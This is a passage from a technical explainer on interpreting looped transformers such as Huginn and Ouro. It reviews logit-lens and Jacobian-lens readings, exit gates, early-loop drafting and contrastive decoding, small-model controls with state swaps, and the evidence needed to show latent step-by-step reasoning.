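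The probes suggest that not everything Huginn computes appears as early as "Tokyo". For the sushi prompt, the answer ranked first by iteration 2 or 3, while on the science questions useful information kept growing for several more iterations. Harder questions may take longer, as Wang and Reid's riddles also suggest. But the curve averages many questions, so it could rise gradually even if each answer became readable suddenly, at a different iteration.

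## What do the loops say when each one is trained to predict?

Ouro's training applied the output head to the state at the end of every loop, so the plain logit lens needs no correction at those four points. Wang and Reid applied it there to Ouro-2.6B on Wikipedia text and compared each loop's prediction with the final one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 1.7 nats (natural-logarithm units) after loop 1, 0.5 after loop 2 and 0.1 after loop 3. If the final prediction is p in the formula given earlier, 1.7 nats means that loop 1 typically gives the tokens favoured by the final prediction about 5.5 times less probability than the final prediction does. After loop 3, the difference is about 10 per cent. The top token matched the final one at about 60 per cent of positions after loop 1 and 92 per cent after loop 3.

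Since these readings are Ouro's own predictions, the gaps measure how far the later loops move the prediction rather than lens error.

Inside a loop, the same lens mostly fails. On eight chat prompts, Wang and Reid counted how often its top token matched the next token Ouro generated. The match rate was 1 to 7 per cent in mid-loop and 64 to 71 per cent at the loop ends, and the rates for Huginn's repeated layers fell in between. These rates aren't comparable with the 92 per cent above because they come from different text and use a different target. Even one layer before the end of loop 4, the divergence from the final prediction is 0.8 nats, more than at the end of loop 2, 95 layers earlier. Whether training applied the output head at that exact point therefore matters more than how close the point is to the output.

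### What the exit gate adds

The exit gate gives another record of when predictions settle. After each loop, it computes a probability λ of stopping there, given that the model has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping after loop t is

```
p(t) = λ_t · (1 − λ_1) · ... · (1 − λ_(t−1))
```

and loop 4 gets whatever remains. The table shows the average probabilities that Wang and Reid recorded on Wikipedia text. It also shows the accuracy that Zhu and colleagues measured when they stopped the model after a fixed number of loops.

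| Loop | Divergence from the final prediction (nats) | Mean exit probability | MMLU (per cent correct) | AIME 2024 (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.03 | 51.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 67.6 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 73.6 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.49 | 74.6 | 64.7 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition. Zhu and colleagues gave it to Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a version fine-tuned to write out long solutions. One wrong token can ruin a long solution, which may be why stopping after loop 1 lowers the score so much more on AIME than on MMLU.

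Wang and Reid treat the gate, which uses no lens, as independent confirmation that convergence is mostly complete by loop 3. But Zhu and colleagues trained the gate on the losses of the same loop-end predictions that the logit lens shows, so agreement between the gate and the lens is partly a result of that training.

The gate also leaves half of the probability to loop 4, although that loop changes only about 8 per cent of top tokens. One reason could be a second training stage, in which Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and taught the gate when to continue. The target probability of continuing was

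```
w = σ( 50 · (I − 0.005) )
```

where I is the fall in loss from the latest loop, never less than zero, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With no improvement at all, w is still 0.44. A gate trained this way will often continue after the top token has settled.

The gate's probabilities also weighted the four losses during training. If those weights were close to 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49, loop 1's loss had little influence on training, and its prediction may be worse than 48 layers could achieve.

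### Three prompts, read loop by loop

Wang and Reid followed three prompts through the loops. They read mid-loop states using Jacobian lenses with a target at the end of each loop, and they read every loop at the same distance from its own target.

| Prompt | Reading | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands | "Paris" ranks first at the end of every loop | Logit lens and Jacobian lens, which coincide at a loop end |
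| The currency of the country shaped like a boot | "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in loop 1, then "Italy" from loop 2 on | Jacobian lens in mid-loop |
| 47 + 38 | "eighty" from loop 2 | Logit lens at the loop ends |
| 47 + 38 | The answer settles only in loop 4 | Jacobian lens in mid-loop |

"Paris" is the final answer, not an intermediate result. The intermediate result would be "France", but the model may not need to compute it, because the Eiffel Tower is closely associated with Paris. If the model did compute "France" first, it did so within the 48 layers of loop 1.

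"Italy" is a distinct intermediate result, because the prompt never mentions it and asks for a currency instead. The change from footwear to Italy between loops also looks like progress on the riddle rather than a sharper version of one guess. However, a chain of steps would require the currency to become readable after Italy, and Wang and Reid don't say at which loop the currency appears. The lens could also be picking up an upcoming word, since "Italian lira" is a natural answer.

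Ouro correctly answered "the Italian lira" to the chat version of the riddle, which Huginn had answered with the euro. Wang and Reid counted the layers and positions where each word was present, using the same strict method as for Huginn. The count for "euro" peaked at 259 in loop 2 and then fell to 188, while the count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the loops. The trend held under all twelve settings they tried. This pattern would be expected if Ouro uses the intermediate result, Italy, to reject the euro, a plausible wrong answer. However, the counts also cover the text of the reply, and finding Italy in the hidden states is less surprising once "Italian" is in the text.

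"Eighty" is an incomplete version of the answer, 85. Ordinary addition would instead give the intermediate results 15, from 7 + 8, and 70, from 40 + 30. "Eighty" already includes the ten carried from the 15, unless it is only a rough estimate of the total. The reading therefore fits refinement, with the answer's approximate size appearing before its last digit. But the early "eighty" and the late answer come from different lenses at different points in the loop, so the change of lens could explain part of the delay.

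### Why the words disappear at the start of each loop

Blayney and colleagues tracked what happens between the readable points in Ouro-1.4B, which has 24 layers. They appended each candidate answer to a science question from ARC-Easy and scored it with the logit lens after every virtual layer. In the later loops, the share of questions on which the right answer scored highest started high, fell over the early layers and recovered towards the end of the loop.

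The left side of the U comes from Ouro's lack of a coda. Without one, the loop itself has to put the state into a form the output head can decode, and that state then goes back into the first layer. Blayney and colleagues conclude that the early layers of each later loop move the state back out of this form, which they call repeated detokenization.

The answer may still be recoverable at a low point in the U. In mid-loop, where the logit lens hardly ever matches the next token, the Jacobian lens could decode "Italy".

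Wang and Reid propose a similar account for the 2.6B model, in which each loop decodes its result into a state that lines up with the output tokens, and the next loop re-encodes that state nonlinearly for its middle layers. Their evidence comes from the boot riddle, where "Italy" was readable in the middle of both loop 2 and loop 3. They multiplied the loop 2 state by the average Jacobian between those two points. The result contained only about a tenth of the "Italy" component found in loop 3, although 27 to 46 per cent of the state's overall size survived. An average Jacobian from the middle of a loop to its end did carry "Italy" across.

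The distance was 32 to 60 layers across the boundary, compared with 11 to 23 within a loop. Distance alone is an unlikely explanation, because the concept persisted across 39 layers in the ordinary transformer Qwen3.6-27B. However, all of this evidence comes from a single riddle.

Wang and Reid also write that the boundary destroys the concept and that the next loop derives it again, which is a stronger claim than their measurement supports. Without input injection, the only information loop 3 has about the riddle is in the states at the end of loop 2. Those states could contain "Italy" in a form that later layers unpack differently for each prompt, which an average linear map would miss. Loop 3 could then start from Italy and go on to the currency, as a latent chain of thought requires. Alternatively, the states could contain only the clues, and loop 3 would spend part of its 48 layers working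 out Italy again.

### How often do later loops change the answer?

Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B's answers to ambiguous questions often change between loops. They used 1,000 items from Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. In one pair, the first question is about how to prepare for the Union Public Service Commission and the second is about how to prepare for the civil service. The answers after loops 2 and 3 matched on 551 items, and those after loops 2 and 4 matched on only 361.

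They also trained linear probes on the states after each layer to predict the answer at the end of a given loop. The probes' accuracy rose quickly within a loop but partly reset at the start of the next, and the state at the end of one loop did not reliably predict the next loop's answer. By contrast, a probe on an ordinary reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, could predict the eventual answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning.

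Zhu and colleagues regard the changes as a sign of faithful hidden reasoning, since the later loops do not merely justify an answer fixed in advance. The results show that later loops affect the answer, but not that the model computes intermediate results, because the answer could also change if each loop only improved a guess.

The figure of 361 is also strangely low, since random guessing between the two answers would produce about 500 matches. A general shift towards one answer could explain it. If loop 2 predicted "same" for 90 per cent of the pairs and loop 4 for 30 per cent, regardless of content, they would agree on about 340. Much of the change could then be a shift in bias that doesn't depend on the individual pairs.

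When the model ran more loops than in training, its answers hardly changed from loop 4 onwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model may be approaching a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues' measurements on the same model make this less likely, because they show that its states keep drifting. The answers could still look stable, since a yes-or-no answer can stay the same while the state changes.

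### Early predictions as drafts

Zhu and colleagues proposed using an early loop for speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a predictor that needs less compute draft tokens for the full model to check. Several groups built such methods in autumn 2026. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) explains that a looped model can draft from its early loops without further training, whereas an ordinary transformer needs special training or a search for layers to skip.

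*LoopSpec* (Cho, Cui and colleagues, 2026) starts work on the next token as soon as an early loop has drafted the current one. If the last loop confirms the draft, the model keeps that work. If not, it discards the work and starts the next token again. The check guarantees the same output as ordinary decoding, or the same probabilities when the model samples.

In the simplest form of this scheme, Ouro drafts after loop 1. A confirmed draft means that the next token is ready one loop later, and a rejected one means that it takes all four. If a is the share of confirmed drafts, the average number of loops per token is

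```
a · 1 + (1 − a) · 4
```

With 80 per cent of drafts confirmed, this comes to 1.6 loops instead of 4. The model would run 2.5 times as fast if processing several tokens in parallel takes no extra time.

Cho and colleagues report speedups of up to 6.83 times across several looped models. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) reports speedups of 3.7 to 3.9 times for the Thinking versions of Ouro, with a more flexible drafting scheme. *LoopAhead* (2026) also drafts from Ouro's early loops, because their predictions often agree with the final output.

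Huginn needs more iterations before its drafts are useful. *LoopSkim* (2026) reports that Huginn's early predictions match its final ones less often than those of the Raven models, which are ordinary pretrained models with a loop added later. With LoopSpec's schedule, the fastest setting on Huginn drafted after iterations 4 and 8 on every task. Cho and colleagues found that in Raven-Llama-3.2, which also runs 32 iterations, the top token on GSM8K after a single iteration matched the final one more than 86 per cent of the time. Early agreement therefore varies a good deal between looped models.

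Since the drafts leave the output unchanged, the speedups only reflect how often an early prediction already matches the last loop's. They show that most tokens need few loops, which fits refinement. They reveal little about the tokens where a hidden chain of steps would matter, because the last loop would reject an early "6" whether it was a wrong guess at the final answer, 7, or an intermediate result used to reach it.

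### Early predictions as contrasts

Two groups used early predictions to change the output, and both called their method LoopCD. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, take the scores z after the first and last loops and extend the change between them:

```
z' = z_last + ω · (z_last − z_first)
```

Some invented scores show the effect, with ω set to 0.5:

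```
            first loop    last loop    contrast
token A        5.0           6.0          6.5
token B        2.0           5.8          7.7
```

Token A is still ahead after the last loop, but B has risen much faster, so the contrast picks B.

This raised the accuracy of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking on AIME 2024 from 61.9 to 73.3 per cent, over 30 problems with 16 attempts each. A variant that combines the hidden states before the coda raised Huginn's score on HumanEval from 37 to 52 of 164 programming tasks (22.6 to 31.7 per cent). Ouro and Huginn each gained less than one point on average across seven multiple-choice tests.

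The gains came almost entirely from close decisions. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the contrast added 6.4 to 13.3 points on the fifth of questions where four looped models were least confident, and at most 0.4 points where they were most confident. The early prediction also had to differ from the final one for the contrast to help. Using Huginn's first iteration, which favoured a different option on 51 per cent of the questions, added 3.07 points, while using the sixteenth, which differed on 7 per cent, added 0.17.

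In *LoopCD*, Yu, So and Park (2026) subtract a fraction of an early iteration's log-probabilities from those of the last one. They chose this method after tracking Huginn's predictions across iterations. For most tokens, the top candidate's lead over the second grew steadily. For about 10 to 15 per cent, which they call hard tokens, the model made a confident prediction early and then changed it. Numbers and arithmetic operators were common among these hard tokens.

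In a test with fixed settings, the contrast improved Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K by 3.2 points, from 33.2 to 36.4 per cent. Applying it only to the hard tokens, 10.7 per cent of the total, improved accuracy by 2.5 points, and applying it only to the easy tokens improved it by 1.4. The hard tokens also matter more to the solution. When Yu and colleagues replaced hard tokens at random, 53 per cent of correct solutions became wrong, compared with 31 per cent for easy tokens.

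If later loops refine a guess, the change from the first prediction to the last should point towards the right answer, and extending that change should help when two candidates are close. Both sets of results fit this. Extending the change can help even where running another loop does harm, so it does more than imitate extra loops. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's score on AIME 2024 fell from 64.7 per cent with four loops to 57.0 with five.

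A latent chain of thought could produce the same gains. The model might compute "6" as an intermediate step, so that "6" leads early and "7" overtakes it later. Subtracting the early scores would then favour "7", just as it would if "6" had been a mistake. The hard tokens are a good place to distinguish these cases, because they include many numbers and their early top prediction loses ground. For each token, a researcher could check whether the early top prediction is an intermediate value in the calculation or a wrong digit.

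## Can a lens find step-by-step computation that is known to be there?

The logit lens can find step-by-step computation in small looped models trained on tasks with known steps. In the clearest case, its top token was the correct intermediate result after every iteration. The same check isn't possible for Huginn and Ouro, because nobody knows which steps, if any, they go through on a given question. If a lens finds no steps in these models, it may have missed steps that are there. Tests on small models can therefore serve as a positive control, a case where the effect is present and a working method should detect it.

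Even with a small model, researchers can't assume that it computes the expected steps, because a model trained only on final answers may learn to reach those answers another way. So they also swap states between runs to check that the model uses the values they read with the lens.

### Two ways to work through a chain

The experiments in *Beyond the Training Horizon* use small looped models with three shared layers and hidden states of 256 numbers. Each example gives a starting value and a list of operations to apply in order. Every value is a single token, and the training loss covers only the final answer. There are three kinds of task:

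- **Knowledge graph:** the values are entities, and each operation is a relation that leads from one entity to another.
- **Polynomial iteration:** each operation multiplies the current number by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed modulus.
- **Finite-state composition:** the values are numbered states, and each operation is a fixed table that lists the next state for every current one.

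The models come in two designs. MR-Loop uses input injection, as Huginn does. It runs one iteration for each input token and gives its answer at an end marker. DR-Loop, from *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), receives the input only once, as Ouro does. It was trained with a random number of iterations between two and eight, and it gives its answer at an empty position after the prompt.

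An invented knowledge-graph chain shows how the two differ. Suppose that Anna's teacher is Ben, Ben's neighbour is Carla and Carla's doctor is David. The input is

```
Anna   teacher   neighbour   doctor   =
```

where "=" stands for the end marker. The correct answer is David, and the intermediate results are Ben and Carla. The logit lens would show roughly this:

| After iteration | MR-Loop, at the end marker | DR-Loop, at the relations |
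|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben | Ben at "teacher" |
| 2 | Carla | Carla at "neighbour", David at "doctor" |
| 3 | David | No new name |

MR-Loop keeps the current person at the end marker. In each iteration, the marker's attention moves on to the next relation, and the layers replace the person with the result. The test used 32 chains of 14 relations, although the training chains had at most 11. After every evaluated iteration, the lens ranked the right entity first at the marker. At the relations themselves, its accuracy was close to zero.

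DR-Loop stores each result at the relation that produced it, and the next relation reads it from there. On 64 chains of 14 relations, the average probability of the right entity peaked at 0.95 to 1.00 for the first 11 relations and at 0.90 to 0.92 for the next two. DR-Loop can complete more than one step per iteration. On longer chains, results were readable as far as the fifth relation after three iterations, the eleventh after seven and the sixteenth after twelve. The timing in the table's last column is only illustrative.

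A researcher who read only the end of the prompt would find the whole chain in MR-Loop but might find only the answer in DR-Loop.

The choice of iteration matters as well, because DR-Loop's readings can fade. The researchers trained two more DR-Loop models on slightly different knowledge graphs and ran each for 15 iterations. After the last iteration, the average probability of the right entity over the first 13 relations was 0.91 in the first model and 0.07 in the second. Yet the second model answered 95 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 83 per cent for the first. A lens applied only after the last iteration would have missed the chain in the more accurate model.

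Models of the same design can reach their intermediate results at different iterations. After the third iteration, the lens showed MR-Loop's third result on the knowledge-graph task, but only its second on the polynomial and finite-state tasks. With the scoring schedule adjusted for this difference, the lens was right 95 to 98 per cent of the time on the polynomial task and 100 per cent on the finite-state task. Scoring those models on the knowledge-graph schedule would have made working step-by-step computation look like failure.

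The readings also show when a chain goes wrong. MR-Loop gave the right final answer on 42 of 64 knowledge-graph chains of 19 relations, well beyond the training length. In 21 of the 64 chains, the lens showed a wrong entity before the last step or two, and only one of those chains ended in the right answer. MR-Loop answered 41 of the other 43 correctly.

### Do the models use the values that the lens finds?

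State swaps show that the state at the end marker supplies the person for the next step. For MR-Loop, the researchers copied this state from one chain into another just before an iteration began. Suppose the first chain has reached Ben and its next relation is "neighbour", while a second chain has reached Emma. If the state at the marker supplies the person, copying Emma's state into the first chain should produce Emma's neighbour.

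The model gave this mixed result, which is too specific to come from damage alone, in 100 per cent of cases at the fifth relation, 94 per cent at the eleventh and 95 per cent at the fourteenth.

MR-Loop also has to keep track of which relations it has already used. When the researchers replaced the state of an upcoming relation with the state it normally has two iterations after use, the model skipped that relation. At the fourteenth relation, this reduced accuracy on the next result to 9 per cent. Adding one fixed vector, the average difference between unused and used states, restored accuracy to 94 per cent. A readout of entities would not show which relations have been used, even though the chain depends on this information.

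For DR-Loop, the swaps used pairs of chains with the same relations but different starting entities. The researchers replaced the state at the fifth relation in one chain with the state from the other, and kept replacing it until the run ended. The reading at the sixth relation followed the other chain in 91 per cent of cases, and the final answer followed it in 73 per cent. Without any swap, the model got 86 per cent of answers right. In the two additional models, the final answer followed the other chain only about half the time.

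Part of the effect of replacing the previous state in DR-Loop comes from disturbing the model. At the thirteenth relation, the right entity normally had a probability of 0.745. This fell to 0.344 when the previous state was replaced with one from a different chain that held the same entity, and to 0.038 when the replacement held a different entity. The probability therefore depends on both the entity and something else in the state.

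A DR-Loop state can stay readable to the lens after it has stopped being useful to the model. In a further test, the researchers copied the state that held a chain's second entity to a later relation. When the state was new, the model gave the correct next entity a probability of 0.650. With the state from five iterations later, the probability was only 0.038, although the lens still ranked the second entity first in 97 per cent of cases. Adding another fixed vector, the average difference between new and old states, raised the probability to 0.698.

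### Does the lens stay silent when there are no steps?

A useful test should also give a negative result when a model has merely memorised its answers. Kohli and colleagues observed such memorisation when they followed one kind of looped model through its training. The task used made-up facts, but its questions had the same form as "Who is married to the performer of 'Imagine'?" To answer that question in steps, a model first has to find John Lennon, whom they call the bridge entity, and then Yoko Ono.

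Within a single training run, the logit lens separated memorised answers from composed ones. Early in training, the model correctly answered questions it had trained on, but the lens did not reliably find the bridge entity. Later, the bridge entity became readable at the first relation, and the model began to answer questions it had not seen. Much later, the model could combine facts that had never appeared together in any training question.

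An ordinary eight-layer transformer never reached that last stage. The lens could find the bridge entity for the unfamiliar combinations, but the model failed to take the second step, so being able to read an intermediate result doesn't guarantee that the model completes the chain.

Kohli and colleagues also found a shortcut that they couldn't have detected from accuracy alone. In an earlier version of their task, models trained on chains of up to 40 relations seemed to solve chains of 80. When they replaced individual states in a 60-relation example, only those near the end of the chain had much effect on the answer. The last few relations often determined the answer almost regardless of where the chain began, so the models didn't need to follow the rest. The researchers then removed the shortcut by changing the relations so that two different entities could never lead to the same one.

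### How can a model skip a step and still be right?

Polynomial iteration shows why some intermediate results are unnecessary. With a modulus of 50 and a final multiplier of 25, an even number always gives 1 and an odd number always gives 26:

```
36 · 25 + 1 = 901    remainder  1
37 · 25 + 1 = 926    remainder 26
38 · 25 + 1 = 951    remainder  1
```

The correct answer depends only on whether the previous number was odd, so using a lens to look for "37" could turn up nothing even though the state contains all the information needed to answer.

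With a prime modulus such as 11, multiplying by any number from 1 to 10 never turns two different remainders into the same one, so the exact intermediate result matters at every step.

The readings in *Beyond the Training Horizon* broadly follow this distinction. With a modulus of 11, MR-Loop showed nearly all intermediate results. With a modulus of 50, it still solved chains longer than those in training, but the early results were only weakly readable and became clear near the end. The model mentioned earlier that gave right answers with only weakly readable steps was a DR-Loop model on a finite-state task where half of the operations could merge states.

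Models also tend to learn the tasks with merging more easily. MR-Loop handled longer chains for all five composite moduli tested, but for only one of the three primes. DR-Loop did so for four of the composites and none of the primes. But merging doesn't fully predict what the lens will show, since some models learned nearly complete chains on tasks that allowed them to skip steps.

These cases are a problem for the positive control. The lens works best on tasks that force a model to keep every intermediate result, and a researcher studying a large model usually can't tell whether a question does that.

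### CODI: hidden steps learned from written ones

CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation) is a training method that compresses a written chain of thought into a few hidden vectors. After the prompt, a model trained with CODI produces a fixed number of these vectors, usually six, in place of the written steps, and then gives its answer. Each vector has its own position, whereas Huginn repeats its layers over the whole prompt.

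The model learns two tasks with the same weights. In the first, it writes out every intermediate result before the answer. In the second, it produces the hidden vectors and then only the answer. A third loss term, called distillation, pulls the hidden states just before the answer in the second task towards those in the first.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on polynomial iteration with a modulus of 50. For the numbers 7, 3 and 4, the calculation is

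```
7 · 3 + 1  = 22
22 · 4 + 1 = 89    remainder 39
```

The intermediate result is 22 and the answer is 39. On problems of this length, the logit lens gave the intermediate result an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 across the six hidden steps. These averages include every layer, so the best layers may have done better. Liang and Pan also trained a separate linear probe for each layer and position, and these probes identified the intermediate result almost perfectly from the second layer onwards.

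Probes could not find the last number, 4 in this example, in the hidden steps, but they did find it at the position where the model gives its answer. The hidden steps therefore supply the 22, and the model combines it with the 4 only at the end.

To test this, Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to the hidden steps and the markers around them. Accuracy on problems the model had solved fell to 4 per cent. Restoring access to the second hidden step alone brought it back to 97 per cent, while restoring access to the sixth alone brought it to only 28 per cent.

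They also swapped states between problems that had the same last number but different intermediate results. The output changed to the other problem's answer in 80 per cent of cases after a swap at the first hidden step, 72 per cent at the second and under 1 per cent at the fifth. The intermediate result was still readable in the late steps, but by then the answer position could probably get it from the earlier steps.

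With three operations, both of CODI's intermediate results were readable in most runs, one early in the hidden steps and the other near their end. With four to 31 operations, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably readable. Giving the model up to 20 hidden steps didn't reliably produce a longer chain of intermediate results.

The merging of numbers explains why the last results could be enough. With a modulus of 50 and multipliers drawn evenly from 1 to 49, 29 of the 49 multipliers merge some numbers. The chance that at least one of the last three does so is

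```
1 − (20/49)³ = 0.93
```

Most early differences therefore have little or no effect on the answer. When Liang and Pan used the prime modulus 41, which rules out merging, the late results also disappeared from the readings. But accuracy, averaged over problems with up to 32 numbers, fell from 44 per cent at modulus 50 to 9 per cent at modulus 41, and results would be expected to be missing in a model that has mostly failed to learn the task.

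### Why does training on written steps make states readable?

Written steps train the output head to decode intermediate results. When CODI writes "22", its final state has to point in the direction that the output head decodes as "22". The same weights also produce the hidden steps, so those steps are more likely to represent 22 in a similar way.

Liang and Pan removed parts of the loss on problems with 31 operations. Without distillation, the late intermediate results remained readable. When they also removed the loss on the written steps, the results were no longer reliably readable. The shared training on written steps therefore seems to matter more than directly matching hidden states.

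The test can't show whether the second change made the model store the results in another form or stop computing them. An ordinary transformer trained only on the answers reached 26 per cent accuracy at modulus 50, compared with CODI's 44 per cent, so written steps may help with the calculation itself.

A model can also have readable intermediate steps without being trained on written ones. MR-Loop and DR-Loop learned only from final answers, as did an ordinary three-layer transformer that Liang and Pan tested. The three-layer model showed a complete chain of steps on problems with five operations, but a five-layer version showed almost none of it.

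The states in MR-Loop are probably readable partly because its training included chains of different lengths. In the example above, Carla is an intermediate result, but she is the final answer if the chain stops at "neighbour". Training on the shorter chain enables the output head to decode "Carla" from the end marker, and the model can then use the same representation in the longer chain.

Huginn has a weaker version of this advantage. Its training text contains many written calculations, and training with random iteration counts exposed the coda to some intermediate states. But its training never linked one iteration to one step of a calculation.

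### What do these successes say about a null result in Huginn?

They show that a null result can be informative, but only if the lens would probably have found the steps had they been there. Let d be the chance that a lens finds steps when a model uses them, and f the chance that it seems to find them when the model doesn't. For a researcher who starts with even odds, the probability of hidden steps after a null result is

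```
(1 − d) / ((1 − d) + (1 − f))
```

With f set to an invented value of 0.05, this gives:

| Chance that the lens would find the steps (d) | Probability of hidden steps after a null result |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 per cent |
| 0.50 | 34 per cent |
| 0.05 | 50 per cent |

In the small models, d depends heavily on where and when it is measured. On MR-Loop's knowledge-graph chains, it is close to 1 at the end marker and close to 0 at the relations. Lu and colleagues' null result on 67 sums used only the last position of the prompt. That would be the right position if Huginn worked like MR-Loop, but possibly the wrong one if it worked like DR-Loop. Huginn shares input injection with MR-Loop, but MR-Loop and DR-Loop also differ in normalisation, training schedule and output head, so we can't tell from input injection alone which pattern to expect.

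Huginn's poor arithmetic matters at least as much. The small models solved most of the problems on which the lens found complete chains, whereas Huginn gets only 19 per cent of one-digit sums right. It may also have memorised some of these sums, because three digits and two operations allow only 9,000 combinations for a given placement of the brackets. If so, the null result would be correct for those sums but would be weak evidence about harder questions that Huginn can't have memorised.

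Tokenisation and merging are possible explanations for the null result, but neither applies to most of these sums. Lu and colleagues chose sums whose intermediate results and answers were single tokens. Adding 1 to different numbers always gives different answers, and only multiplication by zero makes the intermediate result irrelevant. Both explanations could matter in word problems, where a result such as 1,250 may take several tokens and many details may not affect the answer.

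The effect of size is harder to assess. If MR-Loop's three layers have the usual GPT-2 proportions, they contain about 2.4 million weights, and Huginn is more than a thousand times larger. Huginn's states also have about 20 times as many entries, so they have more room for results that the output head doesn't read. Kohli and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over directly to large models, which learn from far more varied text.

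A closer control would be a small model with Huginn's layout and random starting state. Researchers could train it on knowledge-graph chains, confirm the steps with state swaps, and then take the same readings that Lu and colleagues took from Huginn. The null result on the sums would be stronger evidence if those readings recovered the chain, and very weak evidence if they did not.

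## What does a lens reading prove about hidden reasoning?

By itself, a lens reading proves only that the lens maps a particular state to a particular word. Establishing hidden reasoning also requires showing that the state carries the content, that later layers use it, and that each result helps produce the next. The calculation ((2 * 3) + 1) - 4, with intermediate results 6 and 7 and the answer 3, illustrates what evidence each of these claims needs.

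| Claim | Evidence needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A lens can read the token | A rank far better than chance | "6" ranks near the top |
| The state carries the content | The reading follows the content, and controls rule out other explanations | With (2 * 4) in the question, "8" takes the place of "6", and unrelated digits stay lower |
| Later computation uses it | Changing the content in the state changes the output to match | Replacing the 6 with an 8 changes the answer to 5 |
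| The uses form a chain | The first result affects the answer through the second | Replacing the 6 with an 8 turns the 7 into a 9, but if the 7 stays fixed, the answer stays at 3 |

A trained probe can meet the first standard and fail the second. As a control, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on the inputs with random labels. If this probe learns the random labels almost as well as the original probe learns the real ones, the original probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the state.

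Testing the third claim requires an intervention. Removing the content tests whether the behaviour depends on it, and swapping it between inputs tests whether the output changes to match. Testing the fourth requires interventions on at least two results. If replacing the 6 changed the answer even with the 7 held fixed, the model would have a route from the 6 to the answer that bypasses the 7, and the 7 could be a by-product.

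The token ranks that Lu and colleagues tracked in Huginn are relevant only to the first claim. The state-swap experiments in small models, described in the previous section, tested the later claims.

### Editing states along lens directions

Wang and Reid also used the Jacobian lens to edit the states of Huginn and Ouro-2.6B. With d for a token's lens direction and h for the state, two of the edits are

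```
add a concept:      h  →  h + α · d
remove a concept:   h  →  h − (h · d) · d
```

where α sets the strength. A third edit swaps two concepts by moving the state's component along one token's direction over to another's.

| Edit | Outcome counted | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the concept the model is about to report | New concept in the top five | 106 of 133 | 124 of 126 |
| Add a concept the model was not computing | Model names it first when asked what it is thinking of | 31 per cent | 0 of 97 |
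| Swap a concept the answer depends on | Answer changes to match | 73 of 192 | 25 of 192 |
| Remove a concept the answer depends on | Answer stays correct | 30 of 42 | 17 of 28 |
| Remove an unrelated word | Answer stays correct | 42 of 42 | 28 of 28 |

Huginn's 98 per cent in the first row is weak evidence of hidden reasoning. Shortly before the model produces a word, the edit inserts a direction that promotes a particular word, and the model outputs that word. This confirms that the lens directions stand for the right words, but a model that does no hidden reasoning could pass the same test.

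Added concepts had a much weaker effect on Huginn than on Ouro. At the strongest setting, their median rank in Huginn improved from 40,666 to 16,258, and none reached the top 100. The rank of "lightning" went from 15,969 to 3,151 in Huginn and from 7,524 to 8 in Ouro.

Wang and Reid link the difference to per-loop supervision, which only Ouro had. The ordinary transformer Qwen3.6-27B also failed, with a best rank of 173, so size alone does not seem to help. But one successful model is weak evidence for the supervision explanation, since Ouro also lacks Huginn's input injection and had different training data.

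The two tests behind the contrast within Huginn, 98 per cent against zero, differ in where the edit happens as well as in whether the concept is new. The swaps changed the state at every position, including the last one, where the model gives its answer. The additions changed only the positions of the user's instruction, so attention had to carry the concept to the last position.

The third row of the table is the best evidence that later computation uses what the lens reads. If swapping Italy for Japan changes the answer from "lira" to "yen", the model must have computed the new currency from the new country, because the edit never promoted "yen" directly. Ouro's answer changed to match the swapped country in 38 per cent of trials, and Huginn's did in 13 per cent. Part of the gap comes from Ouro's higher accuracy, since without edits it answered 42 of 64 questions correctly and Huginn answered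 28.

Ouro's answer followed 33 of 48 country swaps, but neither model's answer followed any of the 48 number swaps. These edits therefore provide no evidence that either model uses a readable intermediate number. Numbers are the category closest to the sums that researchers have used to look for a latent chain of thought.

A separate test used two-step questions. Ouro's answer followed the swap in 26 of 90 trials and Huginn's in 5. Without an edit, Ouro gave 43 correct answers and Huginn gave 25. These results support the third claim for some of Ouro's content but provide little support for it in Huginn. Supporting the fourth claim would require changing two successive results in one calculation, which neither test did.

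### How can removing a concept mislead?

Removing a concept from Ouro's second loop alone left all 42 answers correct, but this does not prove that the concept does nothing there. When Wang and Reid removed ten directions from the same loop, only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct.

Barez and colleagues define a necessity score for such tests:

```
necessity = 1 − (performance after removal) / (performance before)
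```

For loop 2, this value is 0 with one direction removed and 0.86 with ten removed. A researcher who removed only one direction would report that the readable content of loop 2 is unnecessary.

One reason for the difference is that later loops can undo a small change. Wang and Reid swapped concepts in loop 2 only and tracked the trials in which the original answer survived. In these trials, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of loop 2, then fell to 44 by loop 4, while the original answer returned to rank 1.

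Content may also sit in several directions at once. Suppose that a state stores Italy as 3 units along the lens direction and another 3 along a direction the lens does not use, and that a later layer produces "lira" whenever the total exceeds 2:

```
                                total    output
nothing removed                   6      lira
lens direction removed            3      lira
other direction removed           3      lira
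both removed                      0      something else
```

Removing either direction alone does not change the model's behaviour, although the later layer uses both. Unchanged behaviour after a removal is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the removed content. Barez and colleagues make the same point about probe directions.

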